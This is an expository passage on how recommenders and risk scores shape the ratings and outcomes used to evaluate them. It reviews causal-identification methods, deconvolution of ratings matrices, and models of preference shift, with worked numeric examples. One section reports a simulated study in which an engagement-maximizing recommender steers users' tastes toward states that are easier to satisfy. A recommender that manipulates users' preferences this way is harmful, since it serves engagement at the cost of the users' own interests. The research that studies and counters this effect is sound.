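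People who opt out of recommendations are a poor comparison group, because they chose to leave and had usually used the recommender first. Randomizing who is prompted to opt out can make the comparison more useful. Suppose the service shows the opt-out setting prominently to a random half of its new subscribers, and 12% of them opt out, against 2% of the others. If the average rating in the prompted half is later 0.02 stars higher, the extra 10% who opted out must account for the difference, which means the recommender lowers their ratings by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 stars. This works only if the prompt itself doesn't affect ratings. Detecting a difference of 0.02 stars also takes about 47,000 raters per group, and the result applies only to the kind of people who opt out when prompted.

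Using subscribers who see the recommendations but ignore them as a holdout could bias the comparison, because they may be the ones whose taste the recommender gets wrong. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against the medical equivalent, refitting a score to patients who were scored but not treated. Doctors had reasons for not treating those patients, and the reasons may be related to the outcome.

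Labels from before deployment are free of the recommender's influence, but, as with fixed items, any change since then combines the recommender's effect with outside changes. Liley and colleagues describe the same problem with data from earlier versions of a risk score. When an old model becomes inaccurate, it is hard to tell whether outside changes or the interventions caused it. Pre-deployment labels are most useful alongside a staggered launch or a holdout, where researchers can use them to check that the groups rated alike at the start.

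A service that has already reached all its subscribers can still randomly assign new ones to use it with or without the recommender. After a year, it will know how a year of use changes a new subscriber's ratings. It won't know how the recommender had already affected existing subscribers, and the outside world will have influenced both groups, partly through those subscribers.

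## Working out what can be recovered when every rater has been reached

An experiment on new subscribers leaves out existing subscribers, who give most of a service's ratings. An analyst might be able to infer from those ratings how existing subscribers would have rated without the recommender, but only if the recommender treated some comparable cases differently or the analyst can make up for the lack of such variation with an assumption.

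Suppose the service shows a prediction beside every film and calculates it by a fixed rule, so viewers with identical histories see the same prediction for the same film. The table gives average ratings from one group of viewers with identical histories, and two explanations for those averages.

| Film | Displayed prediction | Average rating | Unaffected rating if predictions have no influence | Unaffected rating if the pull is 0.35 |
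|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| Comedy | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Slow drama | 4 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.69 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly. If the pull is 0.35, the viewers would give the drama 3.69 on their own, and the displayed 4 moves them to 0.65 × 3.69 + 0.35 × 4 = 3.80. The explanations differ only in the ratings they imply for situations that never occurred. For example, if the service had displayed a 3 beside the drama, the viewers would have given it 3.45 with the pull and 3.80 without it.

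The general argument runs as follows:

1. Every rating comes from someone who saw the system's prediction.
2. The prediction is a fixed function of the case, meaning everything on record about the viewer and the film.
3. The analyst knows nothing else about how ratings depend on the case or on the prediction.
4. So for any explanation in which predictions influence ratings, there is another in which only the case matters and every observed rating is the same.
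5. So these ratings cannot show whether predictions had any influence, however many ratings there are.

Step 4 follows because the analyst can replace the prediction in any formula with the rule that produced it. For example, "The displayed 4 raised the drama's rating" becomes "viewers like these give dramas 3.80". Separating these two explanations is like estimating separate effects for a person's height in inches and in centimetres. The prediction's influence is not identifiable because the data lack overlap, the condition that comparable cases received different predictions.

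The argument is valid, so getting an answer requires making at least one premise false. A holdout makes premise 1 false, and random variation in the predictions makes premise 2 false. Retraining also weakens premise 2, since the recommender might have shown a 4 for the drama in May and a 3.5 in June, but the viewers may have changed in between. Premise 3 is the easiest to reject on paper, because almost any assumption about taste contradicts it, but if that assumption is mistaken, the answer will be wrong.

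### Separating the prediction from the case

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when a log of past predictions is enough to measure their influence on outcomes. In their causal graph, the features of a case affect both the prediction and the outcome, and the prediction also affects the outcome. They want to know the average outcome for cases with features *x* if someone set the prediction to *ŷ*, whatever the model would have predicted. They assume that predictions leave the features unchanged, that a model affects outcomes only through its predictions, and that the prediction about one person does not affect another person's outcome.

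With a fixed prediction rule and no further assumptions, they use the substitution in step 4 to prove that this quantity is not identifiable. Leaving predictions out of the analysis doesn't help. Suppose each extra star in the displayed prediction raises the rating by 0.35 stars, and an engineer fits a model to data from the old recommender that predicts ratings from features alone. If the next recommender's predictions typically differ from the old ones by one star, the model's estimates will be off by about 0.35 stars, and more data from the old recommender will not reduce that error.

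Randomising the predictions solves the problem, but only for predictions that the old model might have displayed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this condition output overlap. If a service shifts each prediction at random by up to half a star, it could show anything from 3.5 to 4.5 for a film with a prediction of 4. The service can then work out how people would respond to a new model that predicts 4.3, but not to one that predicts 2. Some businesses can't randomise. The researchers note that a bank would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation prevents.

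Some randomness occurs by accident. If Ana once clicked 5 when she meant 4, the recommender's later predictions for her rose even though her taste had not changed. An analyst could use such slips to measure how much predictions influence ratings, but would need to know how common and how large the slips are.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found two ways to learn from a fixed prediction rule. One applies when the rule is more complicated than the relation between the features and the outcome. In their example, the outcome is linear and the predictor is quadratic. To apply this to films, let *x* measure how slow a film is, from 0 to 1, and suppose viewers' ratings, in stars above the minimum, equal 2*x* + 0.35*ŷ*.

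If the recommender's rule is *ŷ* = 3*x*, the ratings equal 3.05*x*. The analyst could explain them by a taste of 2*x* and a pull of 0.35, or by a taste of 3.05*x* and no pull. If the rule is *ŷ* = *x*² + 2*x*, the ratings equal 2.7*x* + 0.35*x*². An analyst who knows that taste is linear in *x* can attribute the *x*² term to the predictions. Its coefficient is the pull, 0.35, so taste is 2.7*x* − 0.35 × 2*x* = 2*x*.

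The general version has strong requirements. The prediction's effect must be linear and add to the effect of the features, and the prediction rule must not be a multiple of any function that taste could follow. Viewers who ignored the predictions and whose taste followed 2.7*x* + 0.35*x*² would produce exactly the same ratings. Engineers choose complicated models because they expect taste to be complicated, so they have little basis for assuming afterwards that it is simple. Taste is less likely to follow a model's accidental errors, such as bumps caused by too little training data, than its main pattern. But a more accurate recommender makes fewer of these errors, which leaves the method less to use.

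The other way uses rounding. If the service displays only half stars, a film with an internal score of 3.74 is shown as 3.5 and one with 3.76 as 4. Viewers should like the two films almost equally, so if ratings jump by 0.175 stars at the boundary, the pull is 0.175/0.5 = 0.35. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 stars, the service would need about 620 ratings of films close to the boundary on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that jump.

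To apply the result to films far from a boundary, the analyst has to assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add together. The estimate also depends on nothing else jumping at the boundary. If the site lets people filter for films with four stars or more, a film with a score of 3.76 will attract different viewers than one just below the boundary, and the jump will reflect both selection and anchoring.

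The researchers tested these results on census income data for roughly 196,000 Californians, to which they added a simulated effect of predictions. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from the features and the logged predictions, then tested it on outcomes under a very different predictor. When the logged predictions came from a fixed linear rule, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to them and did worse than a model that ignored them. In the film example, it would have estimated that displaying one more star raises a rating by 1.35 stars.

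The second model did much better when the researchers added random noise to the predictions, used a quadratic predictor, or rounded predictions to four values. In each case it matched a model trained directly on outcomes under the new predictor. A little noise was enough with 200,000 cases. With 5,000 cases, errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually. They built the simulated effect to satisfy their assumptions, so the experiments show that the estimates work when the assumptions hold, but not that real raters satisfy them.

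Influence between people is one likely violation. Suppose Ana's rating rises by 0.35 when her own predicted rating rises by one star, and by another 0.10 when her friends' predicted ratings also rise by one star. Randomly shifting one person's predictions at a time would measure only the 0.35, although a new model that raised everyone's predictions by a star would raise her rating by 0.45. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that data from a model that gives friends similar predictions can capture the total effect.

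### Comparing displays with no display

Suppose a service randomly displays either a 4 or a 2 beside the same drama. Viewers who see the 4 rate it 3.35 on average, and viewers who see the 2 rate it 2.65. The ratings differ by 0.70 across two displayed stars, a pull of 0.35 per star, but the experiment does not measure how viewers would rate the drama with no number on the screen.

The unaffected rating depends on which displayed number has no effect. If the number draws people away from their own view *q*, then *q* + 0.35(4 − *q*) = 3.35, and *q* is 3.00. But perhaps viewers have got used to low predictions, treat a 2 as neutral, and add 0.35 stars for each displayed star above it. The unaffected rating is then 2.65. With a neutral point of *c* stars, it is 1.95 + 0.35*c*, which runs from 2.30 to 3.70 as *c* goes from 1 to 5. Displaying other numbers would not settle the question, because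 all these versions imply the same rating for every number the service could display.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, proves the point more generally. It treats "deployed" and "not deployed" as separate settings and builds two models that produce identical data when the system is deployed but different average outcomes when it is not.

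A recent test for the influence of predictions has the same gap. In the method of Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, an engineer assigns a yes-or-no prediction to each case at random, waits for the outcomes, and uses a standard significance test to compare the two groups. The engineer can do this while collecting the first labels, before training a model. The researchers estimate that each group needs

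*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²]/[2(*a* − *b*)²]

cases, where *a* and *b* are the shares of positive outcomes in the two groups and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If 60% of viewers give a thumbs-up after a positive prediction and 50% do after a negative one, *N* is about 190. At that size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so an experiment would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 390 viewers per group.

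Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of a page. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). That effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000, the largest size they tried. They used position as a stand-in for a prediction, so the case study shows that the test can run on real data but provides little evidence about anchoring.

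A negative result from this test is hard to interpret. If a positive prediction encourages half the viewers and discourages the other half, the averages may not change. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that in such cases the test cannot show that predictions have no influence. The test would also miss an effect if seeing a prediction made people harsher by the same amount, whatever the prediction was. Adding a third group that sees no prediction would reveal this.

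Such a group also lets us answer the question about the drama. If viewers who see no number rate it 3.00, the explanation with a neutral 2 is wrong. But hiding the number would not undo the stricter standard that Ana acquired over a year of well-chosen films, so random displays can identify the effect of the number on today's screen but not the effect of everything the service showed her before.

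### Using a variable that carries the effect

Boeken and colleagues show how to use outcomes recorded while a system was running to estimate what would happen without it. Their method requires a measured variable through which the system has all of its effect. They call this variable and the features together a domain pivot. In a hospital, the variable could be the treatment, if a risk score affects patients only by changing what doctors prescribe.

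Suppose that, among similar patients, 10% of those treated and 50% of those untreated have a bad outcome. Doctors who see the score treat 80% of these patients, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. The hospital then asks doctors what they would prescribe before it reveals the score, and they say they would treat only 30%. Without the score, the risk would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%. The hospital can learn this while still letting doctors use the score in every final treatment decision.

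The calculation assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, treatment and outcome are related in the same way whether or not doctors see the score. This could fail if doctors treat the sickest patients for reasons they do not record. The calculation also needs overlap, because if doctors who saw the score treated everyone, the hospital could not learn the 50% risk of untreated patients. In a simulation, Boeken and colleagues used the method to predict, before deployment, that a carelessly retrained model would raise the rate of bad outcomes by about 47 percentage points.

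*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the same idea to forecasting. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave exceeds 50%. Suppose also that distancing always prevents the wave, and that the wave always comes without it. Then no single forecast can be right. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing can both be right, because publishing them does not change what distancing does.

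For anchoring, a pivot is hard to find because the displayed number directly affects the rating. For a changed standard, one candidate is the quality of the films a person has watched. Suppose subscribers who watched mostly excellent films over the past year give the drama 2.5, and those who watched films of mixed quality give it 3.0. With the recommender, 80% watched mostly excellent films, so the average is 2.6. If viewing records from before launch show that only 20% did, the estimated average without the recommender is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.9.

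This method needs only records of what people watched, which a service is more likely to have than early ratings. But demanding people may both seek out better films and score more strictly, which would make the calculation overstate the recommender's effect. The recommender could also have changed people's standards in other ways, for example by displaying high predictions for a year.

Asking current subscribers what they would watch without recommendations is a poor substitute for the old records, because their answers would reflect tastes that the service has already shaped. The same problem arises with doctors who have used a risk score for years. What they would prescribe before seeing today's score may depend on what they learned from earlier scores.

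### Extrapolating from light users to non-users

Even if everyone uses a service, some people use it much less than others. Suppose people who watch two hours a week rate an item 3.2 and people who watch ten hours rate the same item 2.8. A straight line through these two points falls by 0.05 stars for each weekly hour of viewing and reaches 3.3 at zero hours.

But the influence may be strongest in the first few hours and then level off. If the remaining influence halves with every two hours of weekly use, the same two averages imply a rating of 3.63 at zero hours. If it halves with every hour, they imply 4.40. Ratings from people who watch six hours a week would help to choose between the models, since a straight line predicts 3.00 for that group and the two curves predict 2.88 and 2.82. Those ratings would not show what happens between zero hours and two. If joining the service changes how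 people use the stars, comparing users with each other cannot detect the change, because all of them share it.

Light and heavy users may also have rated differently before they joined. Difference-in-differences removes stable differences between the groups by comparing how much each group's ratings have changed, assuming they would otherwise have changed in parallel. This assumption isn't enough when the groups receive different doses, because the comparison is biased if they respond differently to the same dose. *Early life exposure to measles and later-life outcomes* (2023), which studies the introduction of a vaccine, summarises this problem, drawing on work by Callaway and colleagues.

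Suppose the service makes heavy users, at 10 hours a week, stricter by 0.05 stars per weekly hour, and light users, at 2 hours a week, stricter by 0.02. Over the period, heavy users' ratings fall by 0.50 stars and light users' by 0.04. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 0.46/8 = 0.0575 stars per weekly hour, which is more than the effect on either group. A line through the two groups, extended to zero hours, predicts that ratings would have risen by 0.075 stars without the service, when they would not have changed.

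The assumption that rules this out is called strong parallel trends. It concerns how people would have responded to a dose they did not receive, so researchers usually cannot test it. Measuring effects relative to no use also requires an untreated group. *Difference-in-differences with stochastic policy shifts of a continuous treatment* (2025) states this condition formally: the untreated share must stay above some positive minimum, which is impossible when everybody uses the service.

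A group whose use has stayed constant can replace an untreated group for some purposes. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) finds that without such a group, conclusions depend on assuming that the treatment affects different people equally. A service may well have subscribers who have watched two hours a week for years. Comparing them with people whose weekly use rose from two hours to ten can reveal the effect of the extra eight hours, but not the effect of the first two.

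Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, avoid the usual overlap condition by modelling consumption over time, with the platform as a controller that responds to what people consume. Suppose Ana watches more thrillers during a week at home with flu, and the recommender responds by suggesting more of them. Cheng et al. show that an analyst can identify how strongly the platform steers consumption if there are enough outside changes like this and the platform responds to them suitably. This could help a service estimate how far it changes what people watch, which is a separate question from how it changes their judgement of a film.

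A service should not correct labels by extending a line to zero use unless an experiment supports the shape of that line. Comparing light and heavy users can still give a warning. If their ratings of fixed items are moving apart, the service has reason to suspect its recommender and run an experiment on new subscribers.

### Putting bounds on the answer

An analyst who can't justify a single estimate may still be able to justify a range. In the earlier example of a horror film the service never showed to non-fans, the limits of the rating scale alone put the true average between 2.75 and 4.75. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such ranges by assuming that average outcomes change smoothly from one kind of case to the next. They use standard methods to estimate the part of the average for which data exist, then calculate the lowest and highest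 values the rest could take.

Suppose each non-fan watches 20 percentage points less horror than the least keen fans, who give the film 4. If average ratings can change by at most 0.5 stars for every 10 points, non-fans would give it between 3 and 5. Fans average 4.5 and make up half the subscribers, so the overall average is between 3.75 and 4.75. If ratings can change by a full star for every 10 points, the overall average is between 3.25 and 4.75.

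In that example, non-fans would give the film 2.5, so the true average is 3.5, which is outside the narrower range. Khan and colleagues suggest varying the limit to show how much the conclusion depends on it. If recorded ratings already change faster than the limit allows, it is too strict, but those ratings can't prove that a limit is loose enough for people who never saw the film. Still, the assumption is stated openly and can be adjusted, which is better than extending a fitted model into a region without data and reporting a single number.

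The same reasoning applies to hours of use. If the service changes light users' ratings by at most 0.1 stars per weekly hour, people who watch two hours a week and rate the fixed item 3.2 would rate it between 3.0 and 3.4 without the service. This avoids comparing them with heavy users, but it assumes that joining causes no sudden change in ratings.

An experiment on newcomers can help to set the limit for long-standing subscribers. Suppose it shows that the first year of use lowers ratings by 0.1 to 0.3 stars. If later years never reverse this and none lowers ratings by more than a further 0.3 stars, four years of use lower them by 0.1 to 1.2 stars. A film that these subscribers rate 2.5 would then have got between 2.6 and 3.7 from them if they had never used the service. The calculation also assumes that the recommender's effect on first-year users was the same four years ago as it is now.

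That range is too wide to correct a label, but it is narrow enough for some decisions. If the service removes films whose unaffected rating is below 2.5, it should keep this one. More ratings from the same subscribers would hardly narrow the range, whereas ordinary confidence intervals, including those in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* for the stable point of retraining, shrink as data accumulate. A service that reported only a confidence interval would therefore overstate how precisely it knew what the ratings would be without the recommender.

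### Choosing and checking the assumptions

A service can make some of the necessary assumptions true by choosing what to display, but it can only look for evidence against the assumptions about raters.

| Assumption | What it makes identifiable | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The service varies displayed predictions at random | The effect of replacing one displayed number with another, within the range it tried | Confirm from the logs that the shifts are unrelated to the viewer and the film |
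| The service hides the number from a random group | What current raters would give without today's prediction | Confirm that the group was random and had not seen the number on another page |
| The prediction rule is more complicated than taste, and their effects add together | The pull of displayed predictions, without randomisation | Compare the estimate with one from a small randomised sample, since the original ratings cannot test it |
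| Taste changes smoothly where the displayed number jumps | The pull near the jump, and elsewhere if the effects add together | Look for jumps in who watches the film or where it appears on the page |
| A measured variable carries the system's whole effect | Average outcomes without the system, if the service can also measure that variable without it | Predict ratings for a holdout or a randomly delayed region, then compare them with the real ones |
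| Light and heavy users respond alike, and the effect follows a known curve down to zero use | The effect of all use so far | Randomise how much new subscribers use the service, including some with no use; for existing subscribers no full check exists |
| Ratings stay within the scale | A range, often a wide one | True by design |
| Average ratings change no faster than a stated limit | A narrower range | Look for faster changes in the recorded ratings, then see whether the decision survives a looser limit |

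## Reconstructing unaffected ratings from a model of the loop

An analyst can also use many assumptions to model the whole feedback loop, then calculate what the ratings would have been without the recommender. One method works backwards from a single table of ratings. Another estimates from people's histories how their tastes change, then simulates those people under a different recommender. Neither method needs a group of unaffected raters, but both rely on the model's assumptions in place of the data such a group would have provided.

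### Running the loop backwards

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, claim to recover people's own preferences from one snapshot of a ratings matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Deconvolution means undoing a process to recover what went into it. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of two parts:

*R*<sub>obs</sub> = *R*<sub>true</sub> + *R*<sub>recom</sub>.

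The "true" part still includes the influence of friends and advertisements, so the target is the ratings people would give without this recommender. The equation has no unique solution by itself, because any rating could belong to either part. The researchers add five assumptions:

1. The recommender predicts a user's missing ratings from that user's other ratings, giving more weight to similar items. If the user follows a recommendation and agrees with it, the prediction enters the table as a rating.
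2. Every recommendation has the same chance of acceptance within a round, whoever the user is.
3. The recommender has hardly changed any user's average rating or any item's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings.
4. The effects of successive rounds follow the powers of one number between 0 and 1: *α*, *α*², *α*³ and so on.
5. The feedback is weak enough for the effects of all the rounds to add up to a finite total.

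The third assumption lets the analyst subtract each user's average and divide each item's ratings by their norm without losing track of the true ratings. If *O* and *T* are the observed and true tables after this step, *TᵀT* measures how similar the items are, and the five assumptions together give

*O* = *T*(*I* + *αTᵀT* + *α*²(*TᵀT*)² + *α*³(*TᵀT*)³ + …).

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *T* unchanged. The next term adds the recommendations based on true ratings, the one after it adds recommendations based partly on those, and so on.

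Singular value decomposition splits a table into separate patterns, such as a tendency for certain users to rate slow dramas high and thrillers low. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. In this model, the recommender leaves the patterns alone and only makes them stronger. A pattern with true strength *t* has the observed strength

*s* = *t*(1 + *αt*² + *α*²*t*⁴ + …) = *t*/(1 − *αt*²).

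Solving for *t* gives the researchers' formula:

*t* = −1/(2*αs*) + √(1/(4*α*²*s*²) + 1/*α*).

With *α* = 1 and an observed strength of 1, the true strength is −0.5 + √1.25, or about 0.62. The algorithm adjusts the table, finds its strongest patterns, replaces each pattern's observed strength with the value from the formula, and rebuilds the table. The scale of the result is unknown, so it shows relative preferences but not how many stars Ana would have given a film.

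The answer depends heavily on *α*:

| Observed strength | True strength if *α* = 0.1 | True strength if *α* = 0.5 | True strength if *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

The snapshot alone can't show which column is right. If the service never had a recommender, the true strengths equal the observed ones, but the formula still shrinks them for any *α* above zero. The researchers used *α* = 1 for all their real data because it made the recommender's effects easiest to see. That is a reasonable choice for a detector, but it gives no reason to believe the corrected ratings are the right size.

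The model also leaves out some of the ways a recommender changes labels. It treats each rating as either the user's own or the recommender's prediction, so it can't represent the anchoring that moves Ana's rating from 3 to 3.35. It also assumes that recommendations fill gaps in the table without changing the true ratings, so it can't represent the rise in Ben's rating of jazz from 2 to 5.

### Testing the deconvolved ratings

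The researchers first tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 100 items. They generated ratings, revealed some of them, and ran an item-similarity recommender for ten rounds. In each round, users accepted some of their top ten recommendations, and the predicted ratings went into the table. The simulation recorded which entries the recommender had added, so the ground truth was exact.

The method identified those entries well, though less well when the table began with fewer ratings or when *α* was smaller. Its overall score also rose in proportion to the actual influence. But picking out the recommender's entries is easier than working out what people would have entered without it. The simulated users also differed only in how generously they scored and how they responded to a single scale of quality, so there were no groups with distinct tastes, such as horror fans.

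The researchers scored real data by plotting each item's deconvolved ratings against its observed ones and fitting a straight line, ignoring outliers. They expected ratings to stay close to the line unless a recommender was in use. A dataset's score is roughly the share of its ratings that fall far enough from the line to count as affected.

| Dataset | Score | What serves as ground truth |
|---|---|---|
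| Jester jokes, two versions | 0.05 and 0.04 | The researchers' statement that no recommender was running |
| MusicLab, weaker influence | 0.11 | An experiment that controlled what people saw of others' choices |
| MusicLab, stronger influence | 0.15 | The same kind of experiment with a more prominent display |
| MovieLens, three versions of increasing size | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 | A recommender was running, and its effects should build up over time |
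| Netflix | 0.27 | A recommender was running |

The order looks sensible, but the ground truth is weaker than it seems. R Documentation's *Jester Dataset* says the jokes data come from the "Jester Online Joke Recommender System". Perhaps few of the ratings followed a recommendation, but someone would have to show that before using Jester as the example of data collected without a recommender.

MusicLab was a website where people could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts randomly assigned visitors either to see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song or to choose without that information. Sinha's team describes the "weak" dataset as having no download counts. However, it has 7,149 users, the same number as the whole first experiment, and Salganik (2008)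 records in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* that 5,708 of them did see the counts. The main difference in the second experiment was that people who saw counts also saw the songs in order of popularity. The higher score for stronger influence is still encouraging, but a better test would have compared the people who saw counts with the 1,441 in the first experiment who did not.

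For MovieLens and Netflix, nobody knows which ratings the recommender changed. The score rises across the three MovieLens datasets, as expected if the recommender's influence accumulates, but the average number of ratings per film also rises, from 138 to 388 to 1,364. A NIPS 2016 review of *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* suggested that the density of ratings might bias the scores. Density can't be the whole explanation, because Netflix has about 5,950 ratings per film and a lower score than any of the MovieLens datasets.

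Sinha and colleagues think Netflix scored lower because its recommendations matched people's true tastes better. If so, a low score could mean that a recommender had little influence, that it was accurate, or that people's tastes had moved towards its predictions. The labels most need checking in the last case.

The score can also be high without a recommender. If every pattern in a table were equally strong, the formula would multiply all the ratings by the same number and they would lie exactly on a line. Unequal patterns produce scatter, and groups of people with strong shared tastes can create unequal patterns. Gleich, Sinha and Ramani (2017), in slides also titled *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, include beer, wine and food review sites with no explicit recommender. These sites scored between 0.12 and 0.22, with the highest, BeerAdvocate, not far below Netflix. Gleich,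 Sinha and Ramani acknowledge that the method attributes any kind of feedback to a recommender.

Within Netflix, the results partly matched the researchers' expectations. Television series tended to have low scores, perhaps because viewers already followed them, and the first season scored higher than the second for 31 of 40 series. Indian films tended to score high, which the researchers attribute to immigrants using recommendations to find films from home. But viewers who share an interest in Indian films could produce a strong pattern without any recommendations.

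Comparing the scores with logs of what the service recommended would be more informative. The slides list this as an open question, and no later study seems to have answered it. Even that comparison would not be conclusive, since Ana might have watched a recommended film anyway.

### When the influence is strong or lasts for years

The third assumption fails first when a recommender has had a large or long-lasting effect. After a year of good films, Ana scores everything half a star lower, so her average has changed. The method subtracts her new average as if she had always scored that way, which removes her stricter standard from the calculation without any sign of an error.

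The fifth assumption fails if the feedback is too strong. With *α* = 1, a true strength of 0.9 produces an observed strength of 4.7, and 0.99 produces about 50. If the true strength is 1 or more, the series has no finite total. This failure can't be detected from the formula's output, because the formula turns every observed strength, however large, into a true strength below 1.

Sinha and colleagues say that the last three assumptions effectively limit the method to short periods, or to recommenders whose influence is small compared with people's own preferences. A service whose subscribers have all used it for years may meet neither condition. The first two assumptions also cause difficulties because, as a NIPS reviewer pointed out, some popular recommenders don't use item similarities in the way the model requires, and real users don't all accept recommendations at the same rate.

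Another reviewer asked why a service would need to work from one snapshot when it has its own records. A service could replace some assumptions, for instance by taking the item similarities from its software and estimating from its logs how often people accept recommendations. The method is more useful to outsiders who have only the ratings, and they should treat a high score as a reason to investigate.

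### Learning how tastes change

Carroll and colleagues (2022) model a recommender that can change users' preferences, and try to learn from data how it does so. At each step, the recommender shows a user a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may change. They represent preferences and items as arrows. In their simulations, an item is worth 1 to the user if its arrow points the same way as the user's preference, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

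A service sees what people pick but not what they prefer, so the researchers assume a choice rule. The chance of picking an item is proportional to

(its share of the list) × *e*<sup>*βv*</sup>,

where *v* is its value to the user and *β* is how consistently the user picks the better item. If two items are equally common and worth 1 and 0, a user with *β* = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with *β* = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

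The rule is necessary because choices alone can't show whether a user has a strong preference or just chooses consistently. A user with *β* = 4 would also pick the better item 73% of the time if it were worth only 0.25 more. An analyst who assumes the wrong *β* could therefore conclude that a user's preference has weakened when the user has only become less careful.

The method has three steps:

1. A neural network takes a user's past lists and choices and estimates the user's next preferences.
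2. The choice rule turns those preferences into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users picked.
3. To try a different recommender, a simulation generates its next list, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats the process. Averaging many such runs shows where tastes would probably go.

A user's current preferences already include any changes the old recommender caused. The researchers therefore train one network to infer the user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to simulate the user's history from that point. To estimate how preferences would have changed without the old recommender, they use one that shows random items and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". This does not settle whether such shifts are the right target, and a service that shows random items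 still differs from no service at all.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people who tend to adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see. These people's tastes began around one direction on a circle and could move towards either of two others. When shown random items, most people moved to one of these. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed them to the other, where they chose more consistently and were easier to satisfy.

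To prevent this, the researchers trained a recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how well the chosen items suit the user's current taste, the user's initial taste, and the taste the user would have had with random items. Items that suited only the tastes the recommender had created therefore scored lower. The table gives the totals when the researchers used their exact knowledge of the simulated people.

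| Recommender | Current taste | Initial taste | Natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the sum of all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The last recommender did much better on initial and natural taste, as expected, since it was trained on those scores. It scored 30% lower on current taste than the recommender trained only for long-term engagement. Penalising the shifts worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on people simulated by their networks.

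The learned model was better at comparing recommenders than at measuring their effects. It correctly gave the penalised recommender a higher total than the unpenalised one, but it estimated that the unpenalised recommender would score 2.05 on natural taste, when the real figure was −1.09. An engineer could have used the model to choose between the two recommenders, but not to correct labels, because its estimate made the recommended items appear to suit people's natural tastes when they didn't.

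The researchers also gave the networks a wrong choice rule, with incorrect values of *β* for different tastes. The networks still estimated preferences about as well as a calculation that knew exactly how preferences changed, though larger errors in *β* worsened both these estimates and the predictions of people's choices. A service can observe choices, so it could use worsening predictions as a warning.

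This test covered only errors in *β*, not a rule with the wrong form, such as one that ignores people's habit of picking whatever is at the top of the list. Prediction errors also will not reveal every mistake, because different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They did not find this to be a problem in their simulation, where they knew that preferences were directions on a circle.

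A model trained on choices also can't detect that Ana has become stricter about every film. To reconstruct her ratings, a service would need to add a model of how she converts her taste into stars and how that conversion changes.

### Can recommended histories show life without a recommender?

The simulation's success depended on what the earlier recommenders had shown people. In half of the 10,000 histories, the old recommender showed the same mix of items as the random recommender 80% of the time. Each history had ten steps, so in that half the chance that all ten lists came from that mix was 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The networks trained on 7,500 histories, and roughly 400 of those would have been exactly what the random recommender produces, in effect a small holdout within the training data.

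In the other half, the old recommender picked each list at random from a set of themes, regardless of the user, so people with every kind of taste saw every kind of list. But a real recommender shows slow dramas mostly to people who seem to like them. Its records may contain almost nobody who liked slow dramas and then went a year without seeing any, so a model's estimate of how that person's taste would have developed would be a guess.

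Histories gathered entirely under recommenders can therefore show how people would respond to random items if those recommenders sometimes showed similar items for long enough. Using several recommenders over the years helps, as Carroll and colleagues point out, but only if they differed enough in what they showed. Ten recommenders that all offered Ana slow dramas would reveal little about her life without them. A few random items a week are probably not enough to reveal changes that take years, because they never give her a long period away from the service's usual choices.

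Even in simulation, the method was somewhat worse at estimating how people's preferences would have changed under a random recommender than at its other tasks. The researchers think this is partly because they could estimate only each person's initial preferences, not the other things that affect how preferences change. They tested the method only on simulated people, and they expect real people to be more complicated.

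### Planting an influence and trying to recover it

A service can check either kind of model by creating an influence whose size it knows. Suppose it promotes 20 randomly chosen films to a random half of its subscribers for three months, then asks a random sample from each half to watch and rate the films. Raters from the half that received the promotion give the films 3.30 stars on average and the other raters give them 3.10, so the promotion raised ratings by 0.20 stars.

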